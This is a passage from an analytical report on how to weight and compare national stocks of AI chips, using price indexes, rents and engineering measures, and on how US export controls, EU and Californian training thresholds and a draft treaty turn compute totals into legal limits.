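### Comparing more than two countries

The Fisher index is not transitive, which matters once a government compares more than two countries. If a third country, E, has 300,000 A100s, 600,000 H100s and 100,000 B200s, which rent there for $1.20, $3.00 and $9.00, then C is 1.17 times D by the direct Fisher index but 1.27 times D when compared through E (C is 1.11 times E, and E is 1.15 times D). An analyst could therefore choose the route that gave the preferred answer.

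Statisticians met this problem when they compared living standards. A purchasing power parity (PPP) is the exchange rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in two countries, and the World Bank's International Comparison Program calculates one for most countries in the world. The program relies on the GEKS method, whose initials stand for Gini, Éltető, Köves and Szulc. It works in two steps:

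1. Calculate a Fisher index for every pair of countries.
2. For each pair, take the geometric mean of all the routes between them, including the direct one.

For C and D, the routes run through C itself, D itself and E. The first two both give the direct comparison, 1.17, and the third gives 1.27. The geometric mean of all three is 1.20. Repeating the calculation for the other pairs produces ratios that are always consistent with one another.

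But the GEKS result for C and D also depends on E. If E bought more chips, or a fourth country joined, the ratio between C and D would change even if nothing changed in C or D. PPP statisticians limit this by fixing the results within each region before they link the regions. Another method, Geary–Khamis, avoids pairwise indexes by valuing every country's goods at one set of average world prices. Its national totals add up consistently, but the largest buyers dominate the averages, so for AI chips the weights would be close to American rents.

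All of these methods need a price for every chip in every country, but Huawei's Ascend chips have hardly any rental market in the United States. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000, far above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of American exports to China, so a Chinese rent for it would reflect a small and partly illegal market. PPP statisticians fill such gaps by estimating the missing price from the item's characteristics, and they call the result a hedonic price.

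### Hedonic prices

A hedonic price starts from the idea that customers pay for what a machine can do, not for the machine as such. For AI chips, the calculation would go as follows:

1. Collect the rents and specifications of many chip models over several months.
2. Fit an equation to them, for example: ln(rent) = a + b × ln(peak rate) + c × ln(memory bandwidth) + an effect for each month. A value of 0.4 for b would mean that a chip with 10% more peak operations rents for about 4% more.
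3. Use the month effects to see how the rent of a chip with fixed specifications has changed.
4. To weight quantities, calculate the rent that the equation predicts for each chip in the same month, and divide it by the prediction for an H100.

#### From mainframes to Intel processors

American statisticians adopted the hedonic method for computers in the 1980s. Until then the Bureau of Economic Analysis had assumed that computer prices did not change, because it had no better measure. Economists at IBM, working with the bureau, estimated how the price of a mainframe depended on its speed and memory. The bureau put the resulting price index into the national accounts in December 1985. For the 1970s and early 1980s, the hedonic indexes fell roughly twice as fast as an index that tracked only the prices of models already on sale.

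William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, argued in 2007 that official statistics still understated progress in computing because they relied on machines' specifications rather than the work they did. Using performance on standard tasks, Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people did sums by hand. The range is wide because the estimate depends on which task is used.

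David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel showed in 2018 how the simpler approach can fail. The official price index for American microprocessors had almost stopped falling, although the chips kept getting faster. The index used the matched-model method, which tracks the price of each existing product and assumes that a better new product will push the old one's price down. The method therefore relies on competition, as a Federal Reserve (2026) note on software prices explains. But Intel, which dominated the market, had stopped cutting the list prices of its old chips. A hedonic index based on measured performance fell by about 42% a year between 2009 and 2013.

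Nvidia dominates AI chips in much the same way. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts Nvidia's market share above 80% and argues that the company's decisions determine chip prices more than market forces do. A matched-model index of Nvidia's list prices could repeat the mistake. Rental prices are somewhat safer, because many cloud companies compete to rent out the same chips.

#### What exists for AI

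No hedonic study of AI chips with published coefficients appears to exist yet. The nearest is *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI services rather than chips. It estimates a model's price from its capability score and an effect for each month, re-estimated over 13-month windows from January 2025 to July 2026. It then compares the result with a matched-model index and the unweighted average of month-to-month price changes.

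Korinek and McKelvey use a different price index for AI services, a chained Fisher index of the cheapest model at each level of capability. They estimate that the price of a given quality of output falls 94% a year. Neither study would help to weight chips, because the price decline reflects both better hardware and better algorithms.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers chips, but it divides peak operations by price. In hedonic terms, this assumes that customers pay only for arithmetic. Rental prices collected by McDougall and colleagues show why that is a problem. Between Nvidia's P100 and H100, peak operations per rental dollar on Google's cloud rose sevenfold, while memory bandwidth per dollar fell by 41%.

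#### A hedonic estimate from four chips

Sarı's rents allow a very small version of the calculation. The H200 has the same peak rate as the H100 and 1.43 times its memory bandwidth, and rents for 18% more ($4.61 against $3.92). That implies a coefficient of 0.45 on bandwidth. The H100 has 3.17 times the A100's peak rate and 1.64 times its bandwidth, and rents for 2.02 times as much. After allowing for bandwidth, the coefficient on peak operations is 0.42.

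The B200 was not used to estimate the two coefficients, so its rent can be used to check them. They predict a rent of $8.26, and the actual median is $7.99.

The same equation fails badly for AMD's MI300X, which beats the H100 on both characteristics. The equation predicts a rental price of $5.41, but the chip rents for $2.92, less than an H100. Customers presumably discount it because software for AMD chips is weaker or because they would have to rewrite their own programs. A serious study would add an effect for each manufacturer to the equation, and that effect would change as the software improved.

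The coefficients are also less certain than the B200 result suggests. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small model cheaply, lists reference rents of $1.79 for the larger A100, $3.25 for the H100 and $4.00 for the H200. These rents give coefficients of 0.27 for peak operations and 0.58 for bandwidth. The predicted value of a B200 stays at about 2.1 H100s, because the B200 improves on the H100 by a similar factor on both measures. But the predicted value of Nvidia's H20, which has low peak operations and high bandwidth, rises from 0.49 to 0.66 H100s. The 1.5 million H20s in China would then be worth about 735,000 H100s under the earlier coefficients or 995,000 under these, compared with 224,000 by peak operations alone.

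No regression can fully separate the value of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory size as long as nearly all chips improve in all three at the same time. For example, the coefficient on bandwidth above already includes the value of the H200's larger memory. The H20, the MI308X and other chips with unusual proportions because of export rules would be the most informative data points, but they trade mainly in a distorted market.

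### Units that buyers and traders already use

Cloud companies and exchanges have to price unlike chips every day. According to Li and colleagues, at least five different units in AI computing are called "standard compute unit" or something similar. One is used to value chips as security for loans, with public benchmarks used to convert between them. Another is a weighted score of four characteristics.

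Tianyi Cloud, part of China Telecom, multiplies a chip's computing rate by its bandwidth and adjusts the conversion depending on the task. Without any adjustment, a B200 would count as 5.6 H100s, although it has less than 2.5 times the computing rate and less than 2.5 times the bandwidth of an H100. Such a unit would fail the basic requirement that a chip twice as good in every respect should count as two.

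The Chinese company DataCanvas bills its customers in "degrees of compute", a name that borrows the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. One degree is 312 trillion FP16 operations per second for an hour. That is the peak rate of an A100, so an hour on an H100 counts as 3.17 degrees. The unit works like H100e but uses the A100 as its base. China's industry ministry has picked it as an exemplary case.

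#### Compute futures

The most prominent example is less useful than it seems. Li and colleagues write that the Chicago exchange company CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures on computing power in May 2026, measured in hours of one H100 running in FP16, with preset factors for converting other chips. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, which lets a company protect itself against price changes.

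CME's own documents contain no conversion rate between chip models. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (August 2026) lists separate contracts for the H100 and the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month, and is priced in dollars per GPU-hour of that model. A trader who wants to exchange B200 hours for H100 hours does so at the two contracts' current prices, so no one has to agree on a fixed rate.

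The contracts pay out in cash according to Silicon Data's rental indexes. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that these indexes track on-demand rents at "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting AI chips, and leave out the largest cloud companies. Most of the world's AI chips are therefore outside the market the indexes measure.

CME had planned to begin trading on 5 October. Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval from the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), would not come in time, and CME's product page still said "pending regulatory review" in mid-November. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC had meanwhile received more than 100 responses to its questions about compute derivatives. GARP (2026)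 reports that the Intercontinental Exchange plans rival futures on a price index from the company Ornn. Nodal Exchange has announced a third set.

If these markets grow, they will give statisticians public prices up to three years ahead for at least two chips, but not for TPUs or Ascend chips.

### Do rents measure what a chip is worth?

The argument for weighting chips by their rents is that a company that can rent either an H100 or a B200 will switch until a dollar buys the same amount of useful work on both. The B200's rent divided by the H100's then equals the number of H100s that one B200 replaces, accounting for memory, links, software and reliability. For the same reason, statistical offices weight different machines by their user cost, which rent approximates.

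Only relative rents affect the weights. If a shortage raised every rent by 40%, the weights would stay the same. In 2026, however, rents have not moved together.

#### Scarcity

The investor Tunguz, using Ornn's index, reports that the rent of a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026, and its premium over an H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80. By rent, a B200 was therefore worth 1.14 H200s at the start and 1.57 at the end, though neither chip had changed. If a country had 100,000 of each, its total in H200 equivalents would have risen by a fifth even if it bought no chips.

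The relative rental prices of the same chips also vary by source. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page lists a B200 at $3.68 and an H100 at $2.82, which makes one B200 worth 1.3 H100s. Sarı's November medians give a ratio of 2.0. The gap is partly due to timing, because the SemiAnalysis price for the B200 dates from April.

Contract terms affect the weights just as much. By median rent in Sarı's data for the same week, a B300 is worth 2.4 H100s on demand ($9.32 against $3.92) but only 1.5 under a reservation ($5.02 against $3.26). The medians come from different groups of providers, which may explain part of the gap. Listed on-demand rents for the H200 alone range from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

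Even a single source can give two price histories for one chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026, reversing part of the fall since 2023. The company's composite index for the H100 went from $2.84 to $2.80 over the same months. On-demand chips were sold out by February, so the on-demand price had little to do with what a new customer could get.

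#### Export controls and subsidies

Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*, citing the Financial Times, reports that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, a restricted chip, compared with about $10 in the United States. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites Chinese sources for a smaller rise in H100 rents since October 2025 than the 40% in market reports. Export controls separate the two markets, but the direction of their effect on prices varies, so an analyst can't correct for it with a single factor.

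Rents for Chinese chips are even harder to interpret. The Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company, now publishes a rental price for Huawei's Ascend 910B. SMM's *Huawei Ascend 910B-64G-Multi-GPU Node-CN-Monthly Reserved-Retail* covers chips reserved by the month, so it is not directly comparable with Sarı's on-demand medians. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* reports that one version of the chip is selling badly because the machines are in remote centres and hard to move, while interested buyers want them in their own clusters. The chip's price therefore depends on its location as well as its speed.

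Subsidies can also distort the weights. Zhang and Xu (2026) describe how Jiujiang, a city in eastern China, subsidizes computing and electricity to lower companies' costs. A subsidy at the same rate for every chip would leave relative rents unchanged. A subsidy for Chinese chips alone would lower their rents and therefore their weight, so more government spending on chips would reduce China's measured total.

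#### Paying for inference

A chip's rent reflects all the ways customers use it, and inference is a growing share of that use. The H200 rents for 18% more than the H100, mostly because of its memory, which is especially valuable for inference. In a large training run limited by arithmetic speed, the H200 would do about the same work as an H100. Rents are therefore reasonable weights for a country's general AI capacity, but they would overstate the training capacity of a fleet with a lot of memory.

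Rents can also overstate a chip's worth for a particular job, as they did for the H100 in generating answers. Splitwise, a Microsoft system that *Agora* describes, uses H100s to process prompts and A100s to generate answers. It was cheaper than using H100s alone and handled more requests, because an H100 cost about twice as much to rent as an A100 but had only about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth.

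### The case for engineering weights

Engineering weights come from a chip's specifications or from a benchmark. Their great advantage for governments is that anyone can check them. A data sheet is public and the same in Beijing and Washington, whereas large customers negotiate chip rents privately. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* says that AI servers have no public price lists and that resellers change their asking prices without notice. A government can also influence rents in its own country, through subsidies or by renting chips itself, but it can't change the specifications of a chip it has already installed.

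H100e weights are also stable, because a country's total changes only when chips arrive or leave. If rents were the weights, a new model release that raised demand for B200s could push a country over a limit overnight.

However, engineering weights involve judgement, because someone has to choose the characteristic. In the example with countries C and D, that choice alone decided who was ahead. Using several characteristics doesn't remove the problem, because each then needs its own weight. Manufacturers can also design around any published formula, as Nvidia did with the H20, and data sheets don't cover software.

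Benchmarks account for software, but only on the tasks tested. An MI300X counts as 0.89 H100s by the measured factors described earlier, 0.74 by Sarı's rents, and 1.32 by its peak rate. It is worth less than an H100 on the first two measures, and such agreement between independent sources of evidence is more useful than any single weight.

An agency could combine some of the advantages of both by estimating hedonic coefficients from rents in several countries, averaged over a year or more to smooth out shortages, and then freezing them for a fixed period. The weights would depend only on published specifications, so anyone could check a total, and they would be transitive. Customers' choices would still determine how much a gigabyte per second counts against a trillion operations. Statistical offices do something similar when they hold the weights of a price index constant and revise them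 on a known schedule.

Frozen weights would go out of date within a few years as new number formats and kinds of chip appeared, and every revision would change countries' relative positions. They would also preserve any distortion in the rental prices. For a measure of training capacity, an agency would do better to estimate the coefficients from how long chips take to complete a standard training job, since rental prices do not distinguish a chip's value for training from its value for inference.

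How precise the weights need to be depends on the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 13 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies. In the C and D example, the choice of weights changes the result by a factor of about 1.7, and that is an unfavourable case because the fleets were chosen to be very different. Uncertainty of that size would not change who leads between the American and Chinese companies, but it would matter a lot to two countries negotiating equal ceilings, or to a country just below a limit.

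## What happens when a compute total becomes a legal limit?

The United States has used a compute threshold to limit exports of AI chips since October 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below it. The European Union and California use a different threshold, based on the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which developers have extra duties. Few of these rules limit how much compute a country holds, even when officials describe them that way.

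### Chips built to fit under the line

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for sale to China if its TPP, the peak arithmetic rate multiplied by the bits per number, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia kept their arithmetic speed, slowed the links to 400 GB per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

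The rule that replaced it a year later took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the China-wide licensing requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, describes the new rule as a way of closing loopholes. The rule dropped the condition on links, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a maker could have split a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800.

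Chips with a TPP below 4,800 could still face controls if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it was 32 below the TPP limit in the first pair and about 9% below the density limit in the second.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
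|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The 2022 rule was easy to avoid because it restricted only chips that met both of its conditions. Nvidia could comply by reducing whichever characteristic mattered less to its customers. The H800, which it designed this way, was good enough for DeepSeek to train its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

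The 2023 rule worked better, because the H20's arithmetic is too slow for large training runs. But the rule didn't limit memory, where the H20 beats the H100. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speeds.

These designs also made TPP a worse measure of a chip's usefulness. Chip makers had usually improved arithmetic, memory and links together, so TPP had been a fair guide to memory and links too. After 2022, TPP was least reliable as a guide to usefulness for the chips sold to China. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

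### A quota for each country

In the last week of its term, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups by their access to advanced AI chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 18 close allies that could buy chips without limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. All other countries, from Switzerland to Yemen, got a quota.

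According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the quota was 790 million TPP per country, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double it to 1.58 billion. CSIS converts 790 million TPP to 49,901 H100s, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded to "the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country". The quota had to last until the end of 2027.

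#### What the quota left out

The quota did not limit how much compute a country could hold, for three reasons.

Small orders were exempt from country quotas. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives the exemption as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100e. Thirty buyers who each used it in full would have imported more in one year than the country's quota allowed in three.

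Approved companies had their own quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that their chips did not count against the host country's quota. A company from a quota country could apply for approval to hold about 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's quota. An approved American company could place up to 7% of its total AI compute in any one quota country. For Google, which owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, 7% would be about 350,000.

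The count also began on 1 January 2025 and covered only chips subject to American rules, so it excluded a country's older chips and any it bought from Huawei. The 790 million TPP therefore limited only new imports by companies without special approval. Malaysia's total national compute could have been several times higher.

#### Did the quota shrink?

A quota equal to the TPP of 50,000 H100s would cover only 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s, so CSIS argues that it would have become more restrictive each year. But the smaller number of chips could perform as many operations in total, and 21,987 B200s have only slightly more total memory bandwidth than 50,000 H100s.

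The quota would have tightened only relative to other countries' compute. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold each year, a fixed quota's share of it would fall to 16% of its initial value after two years. This roughly matches the rule's aim, which CSIS describes as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule set that frontier at 10^26 training operations.

#### Could a quota country have reached the frontier?

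A country's whole quota, used for one training run, comes to this:

1. Dividing 790 million TPP by 16 bits gives 49.4 million trillion FP16 operations per second, or 4.94 × 10^19.
2. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds.
3. At 35% of peak, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for the main phase of training, the run performs 4.94 × 10^19 × 7,776,000 × 0.35 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

So the quota was just large enough for a run above the rule's frontier threshold. At 15% of peak, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, the run would reach 5.8 × 10^25 in the same time and take about 156 days to pass 10^26.

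Both results assume that every chip sits in one cluster and does nothing else, which is very unlikely for a quota spread among many buyers. Frontier training runs had also grown. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the higher result. An approved company with 320,000 H100e could have done 8.6 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days, so the company quotas mattered much more than the country quota for frontier training.

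Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

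### Half of what Americans bought

The January 2026 rule for China uses a ratio instead of a fixed amount. To get case-by-case review, a chip must now have both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. These limits are just above the specifications of existing products. AMD's MI325X, for example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB per second.

The exporter must also show that its total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, "will be no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP" that American customers have received for use in the United States. The comparison covers "the same advanced computing commodities" and runs from the chip's commercial launch to the date of the licence application.

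For a single product, TPP has no effect on the result. Every H200 has the same TPP, so it appears on both sides and cancels:

chips to China × 15,824 ≤ 0.5 × chips to American customers × 15,824

The quota is a count of chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes in the rule's introduction as 50% of the total product shipped to American customers. Total processing performance (TPP) would matter if exporters could add different products together. It might also matter if a maker changed a chip after launch, and the exporter has to explain any change.

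The size of the cap depends heavily on whether it applies to each product or to all of them together. Americans hold perhaps 14 million H100e, and half of that would be 7 million, about eight times the likely allowance for H200s.

#### How many chips is that?

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s by the end of 2025. It assumes that 85% went to American customers, which makes the cap 850,000 H200s, or about 890,000 H200 equivalents including AMD's MI325X. If the government also licensed every older chip that passes the tests, such as the H100, the total would be 2.3 million.

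IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives a range of 787,000 to 1 million H200s. The two results agree well, but they rest on similar evidence, because no public source breaks down Nvidia's H200 sales by country. CNAS took its 85% from Pilz and colleagues' list of AI supercomputers, which covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

The estimates differ more on how the cap compares with China's own production. CNAS puts the cap at more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, while IFP puts it at about four times. Most of that gap comes from different forecasts of Chinese production, so an official who wanted to set the cap at twice China's output would first have to settle on an estimate of that output.

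The cap also doesn't predict sales. Chinese customs officials told agents early in the year that H200s could not enter the country, according to CNAS. IFP reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it halted production to wait for Beijing's approval, and planned to restart later that month.

#### What a ratio does

When a cap on chip exports to China is set as a percentage of US purchases, it grows as Americans buy more of the chip. American customers had mostly stopped buying H200s by 2025, so the H200 cap will hardly grow. If a later rule applied the same 50% to a chip Americans were still buying in bulk, China's allowance would rise every month without any new decision in Washington.

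This ratio does block the strategy behind the H20. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have no American sales, so its limit, set at half of those sales, would be zero. The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out.

The cap, however, is a condition for lenient review, not a prohibition. CNAS points out that the administration can approve exports above it or change the rule at any time. The exporter also supplies the American sales figure, though officials can check it.

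A separate condition forbids exports that take factory capacity from American customers. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both chips use the same memory parts. The United States would lose 1.7 times what China gained measured by TPP, or about 1.3 times measured by memory bandwidth.

### A limit on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced American chips abroad without breaking export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that the regulations did not cover cloud computing.

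A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100e. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres that already provide more than this to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

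This brings American controls closer to measuring compute by use and sets a much lower number than the earlier quotas. At 35% of peak, 758 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would need more than 14 months to reach 10^25. The chips and their servers would draw about 1.1 megawatts. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, though not all of that is for AI.

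One weakness of the rule as a measure is that the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. ByteDance runs one of the largest in the world, and the chips that serve it could also train language models. An inspector would have to check what the chips are being used for as well as the chips themselves.

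Linked data centres are the other difficulty. Morrison Foerster describes them as facilities networked to share resources and work as one. A company could rent 700 H100e at each of 20 independent sites and train one model across them with a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. It is unclear whether the customer's own software would make the sites "linked". The bureau is taking comments on the rule until January 2027.

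The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips will move on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Nvidia has set its own quota for cloud partners abroad, requiring 51% of their business to be non-Chinese, Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Because this is another ratio, a partner can rent more to Chinese customers if it finds more customers elsewhere. Downing also reports black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, which suggests that the limits are making chips scarce in China.

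### Limits on the work of training

Other laws use a count of training operations. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model carries no such risks, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model trained with fewer operations.

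#### How to count the operations

The Commission explained the count in guidelines of July 2025. Developers add up the compute that goes into improving a model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training text. They can make the estimate in two ways, and it should be accurate to within 30%:

- *From the hardware*: the multiplication of chips, peak rate, utilisation and time used earlier.
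- *From the model*: for a typical language model, about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training text. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and the step that works out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much.

DeepSeek-V3 shows why utilisation matters. DeepSeek has published the figures for both methods. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold.

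DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million hours of H800 time. At the chip's FP16 peak, those hours would allow 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, and at the FP8 peak they would allow 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. A regulator who multiplied chip hours by a data-sheet speed could therefore place the model above or below the threshold, depending on which speed they used, even though the developer's true count is far from it.

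The threshold also counts an FP8 operation the same as an FP32 operation, whereas TPP multiplies each operation by its bit length. A developer who switches to shorter numbers can do more operations on the same chips, and so reaches the threshold sooner.

#### American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes both integer and floating-point operations, as well as those used in later fine-tuning. The act's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

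President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster's peak capacity. Companies had to report any cluster at or above the second threshold, but the order did not specify a number format. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s in FP16 and about 51,000 in FP8, so a cluster of 75,000 could have been above or below it depending on the format.

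#### Why a training threshold is not a national measure

A training threshold applies to the computation done or planned for one model, while national capacity is a stock of machines that could do many kinds of work. Either can change without the other. A country that doubled its chips and used them all to run chatbots might have no new model above 10^25 operations, and a developer in a country with no AI chips could exceed that threshold by renting a cluster abroad.

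The thresholds also have no time limit. A run of 10^25 operations counts the same whether it takes a month on a large cluster or two years on a small one. Capacity figures are rates, so comparing one with a threshold requires choosing a period, such as the 90 days in the quota example. Adding up the training compute of every French model would show how much compute French developers have used for training, but little of what France could do in an emergency.

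### A treaty that counts both

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that argues for halting the development of AI more capable than people, published a draft international agreement that would limit both hardware and training.

The hardware limit applies to clusters, not national totals. Owners would have to put any cluster above 16 H100e in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. The limit is measured by TPP or by memory, whichever the cluster reaches first. For example, an owner could keep 106 H20s undeclared under the TPP limit alone, but only 13 under the memory limit of 1,280 GB, which is the total memory of 16 H100s.

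The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 operations and puts those between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. These thresholds fit the hardware limit fairly well. A cluster of 16 H100s at 35% of peak would reach 10^22 operations in about three weeks, but would need nearly six years to reach 10^24. A developer with one undeclared cluster could therefore train models that should be supervised, but probably none that the draft forbids.

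The declaration threshold fits the training limit even less well if a government hides many small clusters and joins them. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in three weeks. DiLoCo, a method for training across separate clusters, loses efficiency as the number of clusters grows. If the losses in the early tests hold at this scale, a run equivalent to 10^24 operations on a single cluster would take about seven weeks. That run would break the agreement, but none of the hundred clusters would have been large enough to need declaring. Inspectors would have to catch it through chip sales records, network traffic or informants.

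MIRI's limits are also far below current practice. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute as the ban's threshold, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Chips totaling 790 million TPP, the American quota, could complete the largest permitted run in about 16 hours at 35% of peak performance. Governments that signed would have to monitor nearly all of their existing AI chips, because the chips could still be used to exceed the limits at short notice.

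### Do fixed limits wear out?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier because developers have better data and methods. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but argue that it is still the best first filter, because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it.

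#### Better algorithms

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued, performance that took 10^25 operations in mid-2024 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 in mid-2027, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by arguing that they don't have to track a fixed level of ability. If regulators mainly want to find the most advanced models, whose risks nobody yet understands, they will usually find them among the models trained with the most compute, because the developers of those models also have the better algorithms. By this reasoning, a threshold should rise over time. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, compared with one or two when EU lawmakers agreed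 on that threshold.

Raising the threshold over time doesn't work for a known danger. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon stays dangerous when it takes less compute to train, so the threshold for that risk would have to fall. A single threshold can't both rise and fall, so much of the disagreement depends on which risk it is meant to catch.

A treaty ceiling on chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, countries would have to give up about 65% of their chips every year to hold abilities constant. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well. That restriction would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because such research leaves few physical traces.

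#### Computing at the time of use

Developers can also get better results from a finished model, without adding to its training compute total, by letting it work longer on each question or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Hooker lists such methods among the reasons training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

This objection is strong against training thresholds, but it partly supports limits on chips. Anyone who wants a model to work longer for many users needs more chips, so a chip quota still restricts them. But those chips need memory bandwidth more than arithmetic, so a quota measured in total processing performance (TPP) undercounts them. The training count also includes part of this progress, because developers use reinforcement learning before release to teach models to reason at length.

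#### Redesigned chips

The A800, H800 and H20 are the best evidence that chipmakers will design around a limit. American officials have responded by regulating more chip characteristics, and each addition has closed off one way around the rules.

The drawback is that the rules have become harder to convert into a total amount of compute. A fleet whose chips all comply with the limits can still be as large as its owner can afford. Limits on individual chips slow a country down because it needs more machines, buildings and megawatts to do the same work, but only a quota limits the total.

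#### Changing the number

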